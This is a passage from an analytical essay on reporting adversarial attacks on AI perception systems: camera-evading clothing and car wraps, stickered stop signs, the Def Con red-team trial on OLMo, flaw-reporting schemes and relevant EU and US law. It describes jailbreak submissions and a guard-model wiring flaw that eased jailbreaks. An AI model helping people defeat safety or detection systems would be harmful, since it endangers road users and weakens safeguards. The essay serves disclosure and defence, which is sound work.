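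- *Product and version.* This includes the model year, the camera and the software release, because a routine update may replace the perception model.
- *Conditions.* The vendor needs the distance, speed, angle, light and weather. If the attack involves people, it also needs to know who took part.
- *Success rate, with the number of trials.* A short run of successes is weak evidence of how often an attack works, so the report should count every attempt and give the same figures for the unaltered object.
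- *Effect on the product.* "The car accelerated" is more useful than "the model returned the wrong label". If the finder tested only the model, the report should make that plain.
- *Transfer to other systems.* A finder who tried the pattern on five products and fooled two should report the three failures as well.
- *Suggested mitigations.* These are most helpful if the finder has tried them and can tell the vendor how far the success rate fell.

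The finder should also attach the pattern and state the planned publication date.

### A car wrap meant to defeat a camera

Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, has found an attack that he does not want the vendor to fix. His project, noRecognition, creates patterns for clothes and vehicles that are supposed to stop camera software from recognising people and cars. He told Wilmore (2026), in *No Recognition*, that he started the project after he thought of going to a protest and worried that cameras might identify attendees.

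Swearingen's system generates a pattern, tests it digitally against detection software and adjusts it if the software still finds the object. TechSpot reports that, by his account, the system has run about 31 million of these tests and beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried. He told Fast Company (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that beating one detector is now easy for him, but a pattern that beats one often fails against others.

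The first public test on a real camera took place in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes car videos, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris and drove it past a Flock camera. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports that the camera recorded the Yaris but its software apparently did not classify it as a car. The article notes that this was a single test.

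A later article, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), makes the result look much weaker. Without a wrap, the software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence, and Swearingen said that it saves a picture only at 75% or higher. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops explains that the system also uses details such as the wheels and the car's heat.

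Neither article gives the software version, the distance or the number of passes, so an outsider cannot estimate how often the wrap works. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. Someone who goes to a protest in a shirt that does not work may take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

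Swearingen also has a financial interest. His crowdfunding campaign for clothes and stickers sought $5,000 and had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company wrote about it. Finders normally withhold a pattern to stop attackers from using it, but he keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera companies cannot defend against them by training their models on them. The secrecy may protect his customers, but it prevents anyone else from testing what they are buying. He could let an independent laboratory test the patterns in confidence and publish the success rates.

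### Whether people under surveillance owe the vendor notice

Flock does offer finders a way to report. In *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data* (Castaldo, 2026), written six months before the Def Con test, the company invites independent researchers to use its disclosure programme and promises to review every submission. Police use the data in active investigations, so Flock limits access to its systems to testing firms with vetted staff, insurance and a contract, but researchers can test from the roadside without that access.

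Flock Safety has acted on conventional reports. After a researcher reported flaws in its devices in 2025, the company published an advisory for customers and registered the vulnerabilities with the CVE programme. But when a finder emailed the company instead of using its bounty programme, Flock objected that this person had acquired a camera illicitly and that the research fell outside the programme's scope. On 13 August 2026, days after Def Con, the company announced new ways to report vulnerabilities as part of a wider set of privacy changes, according to Security Management.

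Under the CVE rule on imperfect detection, the wrap might not qualify as a vulnerability. If Flock took that view, it would have little basis for complaining that Swearingen had failed to report one.

The police have a more substantial interest than the vendor. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, reports that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use Flock's technology, and that police leaders credit it with finding stolen cars and missing people. A preliminary study suggests that the cameras deter car theft. If a thief can drive a stolen car past every camera unnoticed, the owner loses out through no fault of their own.

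Swearingen answers the worry about criminals by saying that "they can already wear masks". That argument is weaker for cars than for clothes, because the law requires cars to carry number plates so that others can identify them. His wrap leaves the plate uncovered, and Cluley (2026) notes in *An "invisible" car?* that hiding a plate is illegal, while the wrap's legal status is unsettled. At present the wrap would be a poor disguise for a thief, because anyone looking for the car would spot it at once. A clear plate sticker shown by the journalist Benn Jordan is a greater concern for the police. It makes software misread the characters, but people can still read them and may not notice the sticker.

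The people being recorded have strong interests too. Anderson reports that officers have used the cameras to stalk former partners, and that a sheriff's office in Texas used them to track a woman who may have had an abortion. A Californian police department that analysed its alerts in 2024 found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of them. Drivers never agreed to Flock's terms, and Flock's customers are the agencies that watch them. A duty to notify Flock would require drivers to help the company remove their own protection.

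Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Anderson that people with concerns should take them to their city council. That can work, since the campaign group DeFlock counts at least 100 cities that have switched off such cameras or cancelled contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that Chuck Wexler, who heads a policing research group, also expects police departments' own policies to do more than changes by the company to balance privacy and crime prevention. But a council vote does little for residents who are outvoted, or for people who drive through the next town.

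On balance, a person who only wants to keep their own movements out of a database does not owe the vendor notice. Notice is usually meant to protect people the attack could hurt, and one conspicuous car missing from the log hurts hardly anybody. With the wrap, the camera still works for every other car, whereas sawing the camera down, or holding a sign in front of it as one protester in Minnesota does, stops the police from finding anyone's car. The answer would change if a cheap, inconspicuous version became common among thieves. Even then, the vendor learns that the weakness exists from a public demonstration such as the one at Def Con.

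Swearingen may owe notice to a different group of vendors, the makers of driver-assistance systems. These systems also have to detect people, and a pattern that hides a pedestrian from a surveillance camera might hide the same pedestrian from an approaching car. There is no evidence that his patterns do this, and a car with radar or lidar may detect the wearer anyway. But the possible victim is his own customer, who would have no reason to expect the danger. Before selling the clothes, he could test them against driving systems or send samples in confidence to carmakers that agree not to share the patterns with camera companies.

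## Reporting flaws outside the vulnerability system

A finder could report the stickered stop sign as a flaw and avoid the argument over whether it is a vulnerability. Several researchers want a channel for AI flaws alongside the vulnerability system. Others think the existing system can handle such reports with modest changes.

### What counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues, who proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure in 2024, define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The intent is the vendor's stated purpose for the model, preferably with performance figures. The scope covers the model's declared limits, mainly known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year.

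This definition requires neither an attacker nor a security policy, so it can include a car that misreads signs in low sun or a hiring model that favours one group of applicants. The CVE definition may exclude both.

In another respect the flaw definition is narrower than the CVE definition, which is the same for every product, because whether something is a flaw depends on the vendor's own documents. One sample statement from Cattell and colleagues lists a type of adversarial example as a known problem and warns against using the model in sensitive applications. A report of that attack on that model would be out of scope, however well the attack worked.

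A later paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), avoids this difficulty by defining a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This closely follows the second part of the CVE definition but no longer limits the policy to security. The finder doesn't have to show that the carmaker promised to resist altered signs, because a car that drives through a stop sign violates a safety policy that no carmaker would deny having.

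### How Coordinated Flaw Disclosure works

The process that Cattell and colleagues propose has six steps:

1. *Documentation.* The vendor publishes a model card, a document that sets out the intent and scope. It covers the whole system, including any filters around the model.
2. *Report.* The finder submits sample inputs and the unwanted outputs, and argues that they contradict the card. A single sample is enough.
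3. *Triage.* The vendor checks that the samples support the report.
4. *Review.* The vendor decides whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can reject the report as out of scope, as intended behaviour, or on statistical grounds if the samples are unrepresentative.
5. *Adjudication.* The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor will not show the finder.
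6. *Identifier.* An accepted flaw receives a number under a proposed system called Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE). The samples stay on file so that software can rerun them on later versions of the model.

The CFE process borrows heavily from the CVE system. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell describes its changes as the minimum needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. He adds that the paper doesn't discuss CFE's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested it.

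### The stop sign in the flaw process

The stop-sign report could stall at the start if the carmaker has published an owner's manual but no model card. The finder has a clear case if a card states that the car recognises stop signs in daylight and people can still read the stickered sign. But the vendor can reject the report if the card excludes altered signs, so a vendor that promises less is accountable for less, as with vulnerabilities.

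The exclusion has to fit the attack, though. The sample statement mentions "L2 norm" adversarial examples, which limit the total change to the image:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \epsilon,$$

where $i$ runs over the pixel values and $\epsilon$ is usually small. Conspicuous stickers may exceed that limit, so the exclusion might not cover them. A carmaker also can't simply rely on its supplier's card. If the supplier warns against sensitive uses, putting the model in a car ignores the warning.

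Cattell and colleagues offer another safeguard for general-purpose models. A use that the model card does not mention comes into scope once enough people adopt it, though the paper does not set the threshold. If extended to cars, this rule could stop a carmaker from relying on a manual that many drivers ignore.

Keeping the samples is useful because a carmaker could rerun them after every update to see whether an old error had returned, though they cannot replace driving a car past the sign.

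The vendor's right to reject a report on statistical grounds is the most serious obstacle. The panel would consider whether an unbiased sample also contradicts the card. If that sample consists of ordinary road signs, it would hide the attack, much as an overall error rate does. For deliberate attacks, the panel should instead ask for an unbiased sample of attempts, including failed ones.

Even an accepted report might get little attention. The paper notes that adversarial examples often have low priority because simple measures such as image compression can defeat them. It also describes physical patches as hard to carry out. A successful test on the car itself would answer both objections.

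### The trial at Def Con

In August 2024, the second Generative Red Team event at Def Con tested parts of the process on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports over two days. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. They had deliberately made the claims in OLMo's model card too ambitious to give participants plenty to contradict.

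Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety, acted as the vendor. They judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card. According to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the reports showed one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic flaw.

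McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports were accepted, but the payments set an upper limit. The smallest bounty was $50, and one participant earned $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. Therefore, at most 110 of the 200 reports could have earned anything. The number is probably much lower, because other participants could also win $500 bounties.

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* records that after half a day the judges raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 tier for single prompts that contradicted the card. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the day. Still, McGregor and colleagues believe the early payments kept one participant from giving up. He was a security engineer who began with single jailbreaks, later demonstrated systematic failures, and earned $2,350.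 A carmaker could similarly pay a small sum for a promising first result, which would help the finder afford repeated test drives.

#### What the organisers learned

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts that failed. Road tests usually have no such record. Suppose a car misreads 5% of clean signs, and a finder drives past a sticker that has no effect 100 times. The chance of at least five errors is

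$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{100-k} \approx 0.56.$$

A finder who reported only those five errors could make a useless sticker look effective. Submitting video of every approach would largely prevent this.

The judges also found a mistake in their own setup. A companion model, WildGuard, was meant to catch harmful requests to OLMo. When it caught one, the system told OLMo to refuse but didn't guarantee a refusal, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants did not know how the two models were connected. Similarly, someone testing a car can't tell whether an error comes from the sign reader or from the software that uses its output.

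McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, which sometimes requires a specialist. They advise vendors to consider prohibiting any use for which the vendor cannot judge reports. The vendor of a general chatbot, for example, might prohibit its use for medical advice. A carmaker cannot realistically exclude stop signs, so it would have to hire or train people who can assess attacks on them.

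The trial also exposed a weakness in defining flaws by documentation, because changing the documentation can resolve a report without changing the model. A participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the judges changed the model card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to substantially reduce harm among responsible users, but they did not measure this. A carmaker could likewise close the stop-sign report by adding a warning to the manual, but that would not protect anyone at the junction.

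The trial shows that a well-staffed vendor can handle many flaw reports quickly, at least for a language model. It is weaker evidence for the independent panel. Longpre and colleagues write that such a panel mediated disputes, but McGregor and colleagues describe only volunteers who helped participants argue their case before the vendor's judges. The trial's model card was also designed to fail, and a commercial vendor would write a more cautious one.

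### Standard reports and shared coordination

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure mainly concerns one finder and one vendor, but a single pattern may fool products from several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, 2025) addresses this problem for general-purpose AI. It calls for standard protections for researchers, better reporting infrastructure and coordinated disclosure, according to a co-author's summary for Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform.

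*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports. Finders would use a standard template and tag each report with the affected model and the type of harm. Companies and agencies would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with a Llama model. This would work for a car's sign reader if the finder knew which model it used, but outsiders often don't know.

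#### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, implements some of these ideas. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, which a vendor needs to know before it can agree to an embargo.

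The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the form does not accept. An untested stop-sign attack has caused no harm but could be used with bad intent, so it would presumably count as a vulnerability. A misreading caused by low sun would count as a hazard. The finder can download the finished report in a format that other organisations' software can process, and choose who should receive it.

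Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) call the system a demo in their launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and say that only a few organisations receive reports through it so far. The system is intended for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it is a poor fit for a carmaker's sign reader, although someone who finds a flaw in one could still download the report and email it to the carmaker. It is a better fit for the attack in which a printed sign made a GPT-controlled robot drive on, because that attack involves a general-purpose model from a known developer.

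Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

#### Which channels would take an attack on perception?

The comparison by Longpre and colleagues classifies channels by whether they take vulnerabilities, hazards or incidents, but does not cover whether they accept attacks on cameras or other sensors. The last column below is therefore an estimate based on each channel's stated purpose.

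| Channel | What it is for | Would it take the stop-sign attack? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any vendor's products | Probably, since its 2020 note covers attacks with physical objects |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in which someone attacked an AI system | More likely after a real attack than after a demonstration |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A public record of AI vulnerabilities and hazards | Probably |
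| AI Incident Database | Incidents that have appeared in the news | Perhaps, after press coverage |
| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | Bounties and coordination for AI flaws | Unclear |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw in general-purpose AI | The form would, but the report might not reach the carmaker |

MITRE's channel is the closest match in subject because it focuses on adversarial attacks against machine learning. MITRE launched its incident-sharing initiative in October 2024 to collect data on AI systems "attacked in the wild", according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). A finder who has successfully tested an attack only on a closed track has no such incident to share. CERT/CC is the better choice for that finder because it can contact several vendors and doesn't require that anyone was harmed.

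### The case for using the existing system

In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper from November 2021, Dempsey and Grotto argue that attacks on AI already fit within vulnerability disclosure. They start from confidentiality, integrity and availability. An altered input that causes a wrong result damages the system's integrity. If the operator then stops trusting the system and switches it off, the attacker has made it unavailable too.

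Dempsey and Grotto recommend that organisations amend or interpret their disclosure policies to cover models, algorithms and training data. A carmaker might only need to add a sentence inviting reports of altered road signs. They are unsure whether CVE identifiers and CVSS scores can be adapted to machine learning, but they don't think disclosure has to wait for an answer. They also warn that disclosure achieves little if the organisation has nobody to deal with the reports.

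Their argument covers only deliberate attacks, and they leave unintentional failures as a separate question. It therefore applies to the stickers but not to failures caused by low sun or a striped fence. A channel for reporting flaws is most useful for failures like these, which involve no attacker.

Musser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2023 report on the expert workshop. Participants recommended experimenting with the existing processes, and didn't think the differences described in the report justified a separate set. Retraining a model can be expensive and can make it worse at ordinary tasks, and an attack may stop working after an update or work on only some versions of a model.

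The workshop's advice came with conditions that bring it closer to the case for flaw reporting. Musser and colleagues caution against giving AI reports to an existing security team without extra training and resources. They note that AI vulnerabilities may in some respects resemble algorithmic bias more than software bugs, and encourage security researchers to consult people who study bias.

These two publications are not independent. Dempsey co-wrote both, and Spring, who led the thought experiment about CVE identifiers, co-wrote the workshop report and commented on the Stanford paper. The other side's work also overlaps, since Ghosh worked on Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the Def Con trial and FLARE-AI. The number of publications on each side is therefore a poor measure of how many experts agree.

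### What a CVE identifier sets in motion

A flaw report suits a perceptual error better than a vulnerability report does. It can cover failures that involve no attacker, and reporters are expected to give success rates rather than identify a faulty line of code. But organisations already have staff, software and budgets for vulnerabilities. Many require a fix for every CVE identifier within a set time, as Spring and colleagues point out. According to Dempsey and Grotto, US federal agencies have been required since 2020 to publish disclosure policies and set timelines for resolving reported vulnerabilities. At first, no comparable rules would apply to CFE numbers.

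A CVE identifier is more useful for a laptop than for a car. A company with 10,000 laptops can look up the identifier for a Windows Hello flaw, find the affected machines and install the patch. A driver is unlikely to check the CVE list and can't retrain the system that reads road signs. CSET expects fixes for machine learning to be slower and less complete than ordinary patches, with users taking on more of the work. A disclosure deadline is of little use to people who have no fix to apply.

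A finder can report a problem to FLARE-AI without first deciding whether it counts as a vulnerability, because FLARE-AI can pass reports to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts can then contact the affected vendors and issue CVE identifiers where appropriate.

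This is better than two separate systems, but it gives vendors a way to delay. A carmaker could move an inconvenient vulnerability report to a flaw channel that has no deadlines. To prevent this, a vendor that reclassifies a report should keep the original date and any deadline it has agreed with the finder. If it considers the attack a flaw but not a vulnerability, it can decline to request a CVE identifier, but it still owes the finder an answer by that deadline.

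## What vendors are obliged to do

The law doesn't require a carmaker to request a CVE identifier for an attack that uses stickers to make its cars misread a stop sign. The CVE system is voluntary, and its rules bind only the organisations that choose to assign identifiers. Some laws may still require the carmaker to act on a report of the attack, and most of them apply regardless of what the carmaker calls the problem.

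### Five separate duties

"The vendor must treat it as a vulnerability" could mean that the vendor has to do any of these things:

- *Receive* the report, which takes a working address and somebody who reads what arrives.
- *Assess* whether the attack works on the product and what harm it could do.
- *Reduce the risk*, for example by retraining the model, adding a check or limiting the feature.
- *Inform* users or an authority.
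- *Pay* the finder.

A vendor can owe some of these duties and not others. If it cannot reduce the risk, it may still owe its users a warning. Tesla read and praised Keen Lab's report on road stickers without paying for it. An EU act currently requires the maker of a home security camera to warn the authorities within a day of learning that a burglar has exploited a vulnerability in the camera, but does not yet require the maker to accept reports from finders.

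### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products that connect to a device or network. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An earlier EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could harm information systems, their users or other people. Neither definition mentions code, and the definition of a vulnerability makes no exception for physical attacks or imperfect detection, which give vendors most of their grounds for refusal under the CVE rules. A camera that fails to detect anyone wearing a certain pattern has at least a susceptibility.

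The preamble lists adversarial attacks among "AI specific vulnerabilities", but only in a passage about high-risk AI systems, and a preamble creates no duties by itself. Still, a vendor would struggle to explain why "vulnerability" should mean something narrower for an ordinary camera.

The act's list of security requirements gives the vendor a better argument. Products must protect data against unauthorised manipulation, but a picture of a patterned jacket is accurate, and nobody has manipulated it. The requirement to protect the availability of essential functions applies more clearly, because an alarm that stays silent has failed at its main function.

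#### Which products the act covers

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers a product only if its expected use includes a data connection. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance counts a connection only if it carries information that a source has deliberately encoded and the receiver can decode. A camera's view of the street probably doesn't qualify, so a camera with no data connection to another device or network would fall outside the act. A camera with the same lens and AI model would be covered if it used Wi-Fi or sent data to a computer over USB.

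The act does not cover cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-safety regulation. However, Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the exemption does not cover everything fitted to a car. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give sensors as an example of hardware that can be a separate product. So the act could cover a dashboard camera that a driver buys separately, unless vehicle law covers it too, even though it does not cover a factory-fitted camera with the same model.

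#### What applies now

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. It must send both to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform the affected users. These duties cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

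A finder's report does not trigger these obligations. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and the preamble exempts discoveries made in good-faith testing. Evidence may also be scarce for attacks on perception. If a pattern prevents a camera from detecting anything, the camera may send no alert and save no clip.

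A final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so a vendor that never develops one has no deadline for the report.

#### What applies from December 2027

The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. For products placed on the market from that date, a manufacturer must have a contact point and a policy on coordinated disclosure, though bounty programmes remain optional. It must record relevant information from third parties and, where applicable, update its risk assessment. It must also "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose, normally for at least five years. If the fault lies in a component, such as a supplier's model, the manufacturer must tell the supplier and share any fix it has developed.

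The guidance does not let manufacturers set their own standard for acceptable risk. According to Orrick, it allows some risk to remain, but the amount cannot depend on a manufacturer's costs or commercial strategy. If the available measures cannot adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, a company might have to stop selling a camera as a burglar alarm if a cheap printed pattern reliably defeats it.

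Manufacturers must tell the public about *fixed* vulnerabilities once an update is available, but a vendor could argue that a perceptual error it has only made rarer is not fixed and so need not be disclosed. The instructions for use must also mention known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, but this doesn't help someone who installed the camera years ago and no longer has the instructions.

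### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act names adversarial examples in its binding text. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protective measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits the stickered stop sign.

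The requirement does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the new dates given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, including some biometric ones, must comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

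Article 15 of the AI Act will not bind carmakers directly. The act puts vehicle-approval law on a separate list and only requires the Commission to take the act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A home camera that merely detects people is probably not a high-risk system, though one that identifies passers-by from their faces might be.

### UN Regulation 155

Carmakers in the EU must follow a different regulation, UN Regulation 155, which requires them to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity and to prove that each vehicle type is protected before it can receive approval, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. It covers cars, vans and lorries, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software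 Updating*.

The text on EUR-Lex defines a vulnerability as a "weakness of an asset or mitigation" that a threat can exploit, and a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. These definitions cover a sign reader that stickers can fool. Read literally, they don't require an attacker, since snow can also cause an unwanted incident.

An example in the regulation's annex of threats supports the broad reading. It describes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for instance by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor. The magnet, like stickers on a road sign, leaves the software untouched. But an attacker needs physical access to the car's hardware to use the magnet, so the example does not settle what an approval authority would decide about a road sign.

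If the regulation covers the attack, the carmaker must monitor and assess it, respond within a reasonable time if a response is needed, and report on its monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation does not entitle the finder to a reply.

### American guidance and recall law

NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, recommends in its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) that manufacturers consider "road sign modification", the blinding of cameras and the "excitation of machine learning false positives". The last means making a model detect something that isn't there, as phantoms do. Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles* reproduces the recommendation.

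The agency also wants companies to create their own policies for vulnerability reports, according to JD Supra's *NHTSA issues updated cybersecurity best practices for the safety of modern vehicles*. But the guidance is not binding, as Hunton's *NHTSA Publishes Final Cybersecurity Best Practices* points out. A carmaker could consider the risk and do nothing, though it can no longer credibly argue that nobody could have foreseen altered signs.

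Under recall law, a manufacturer that concludes in good faith that its vehicles have a safety defect must notify the agency, generally within five working days. It must also tell the owners and provide a remedy, normally free of charge. A federal court held in a case against General Motors that these duties also arise when the manufacturer *should* have recognised the defect, so a manufacturer that refuses to look into a report risks breaching them.

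The carmaker has to decide whether the attack poses an unreasonable risk, regardless of whether it counts as a vulnerability. The answer is uncertain for a sticker that works at one junction. Past recalls over perception failures followed real collisions, and a finder's test on a closed track cannot provide evidence of one.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. It applies, through the national laws that implement it, to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and has no exemption for cars. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the injured person does not have to show the manufacturer was careless.

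Several provisions bear on a stickered sign:

- *Third parties.* If a defect and a stranger's action together cause the damage, the stranger's part in it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The injured person's own fault can reduce it, which may matter if a driver was not watching the road.
- *State of knowledge.* A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Researchers have published attacks on sign readers since 2017, so this defence looks weak.
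- *Updates.* A manufacturer that controls a product's software can be liable for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.
- *Better products.* A product is not defective solely because a better one exists. The newer Mobileye camera that read McAfee's taped sign correctly would not, by itself, prove that an older one was defective.

An injured person normally has to prove the defect, but a court must presume it if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a finder's report and the company's notes on it.

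Refusing to accept such reports is a poor way for a vendor to limit its legal risk. The state-of-knowledge defence depends on what anybody could have discovered, so a vendor gains nothing under it by staying ignorant. A vendor that has tested the attack and recorded its reasons can argue more convincingly that the product was safe enough.

The directive does not order anyone to fix a product or warn its users. It gives vendors a financial reason to do so.

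| Law or guidance | Does it cover perceptual attacks? | Whom does it bind? | Does it apply in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably | Makers of connected products sold in the EU, except cars under vehicle-safety law | Reporting duties only; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, by name | Providers of high-risk AI, but not carmakers directly | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
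| UN Regulation 155 | Probably | Vehicle makers seeking approval in the EU, Great Britain and other places that apply it | Yes |
| NHTSA guidance | Yes, including altered signs | Nobody | Yes, as advice |
| US recall law | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if the product is defective | Makers of products sold in the EU, through national law | Only for products placed on the market after 8 December |

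### Two reports, two vendors

Suppose a finder puts stickers on a stop sign on a closed track, and a recent car fails to register the sign in 8 of 10 approaches. The car registers the plain sign every time. The manufacturer sells this model in the EU and the United States.

A second finder sticks a printed pattern on a jacket and wears it in front of a Wi-Fi security camera sold in the EU. The camera sends no alert in 9 of 10 attempts, but it always sends one when the jacket has no pattern. Both finders write to the vendor, and nobody knows of a criminal who has used either method.

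The table shows what each vendor owes, assuming that Regulation 155 and the Cyber Resilience Act cover these attacks.

| Duty | Car, EU | Car, US | Camera sold today, EU | Camera sold after 11 December 2027, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Must monitor for vulnerabilities, but no clear duty to take outside reports | Advised | Not yet | Yes |
| Assess | Yes | In effect, because of recall law | Not yet | Yes |
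| Reduce the risk | Yes, if it calls for a response | If it is a safety defect | Not yet | Yes, in proportion to the risk |
| Inform authorities | In a report at least once a year | If it is a safety defect | Only after malicious use | Only after malicious use |
| Inform users | Not under Regulation 155 | If it is a safety defect | Only after malicious use | After malicious use, after a fix, and in the instructions |
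| Pay | No | No | No | No |

The table covers only the laws discussed here. EU vehicle-approval law, for example, separately requires carmakers to act on serious risks, and general product-safety law may apply to a camera that endangers people.

If a burglar wears the pattern and the police show the camera's maker convincing evidence at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the maker must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, what they can do about it, such as adding a sensor to the door. These duties apply even if the maker ignored the finder's report about the same pattern six months earlier.

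Compensation could also differ between the two cases. A pedestrian injured when the car runs the stickered sign can claim against the carmaker if the new directive covers that car and the court finds it defective. The camera's owner may have no such claim for a stolen television, because the directive covers injury, damaged or destroyed property and lost data, but not stolen property.

### A moral argument for doing more

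A camera maker in the EU can legally ignore the finder's report for another year, and an American carmaker can do the same if it reasonably sees no safety defect. There is a moral case that both should do more:

1. The vendor sells the product for places it does not control, where strangers can put things in front of the camera.
2. Somebody has told the vendor about an attack that works on the product.
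3. The vendor can lower the risk at reasonable cost.
4. The people at risk cannot lower it themselves.
5. A vendor that knows of a risk from its own product, and can lower it at reasonable cost when those at risk cannot, ought to do so.
6. Therefore, the vendor ought to lower the risk.

The first premise holds for cars and doorbells but is weaker for warehouse robots, because a warehouse's operator can control what people bring in.

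A vendor can't use the second premise to excuse itself if it was never told of a problem because it chose not to provide an address for reports. If it sells a product for uncontrolled places, people who discover what goes wrong there ought to be able to reach it. The duty to receive reports therefore comes before the duty to act on them.

A vendor that doubts the third premise has to investigate before it can reject it, which gives it a duty to assess. The cost may include new dangers as well as money. Suppose 200,000 cars each pass 20 stop signs a day, and a model retrained to resist stickers misses one more genuine sign in every million. (These numbers are invented.) The retraining then causes

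$$200{,}000 \times 20 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 4$$

extra misses a day, or 1,460 a year. Now suppose a stickered sign stays up for ten days, 50 of these cars pass it each day, and the attack works 85% of the time. That causes 425 misses. Even if retraining stopped the attack completely, it would reduce the total number of misses only if there were at least four such signs a year.

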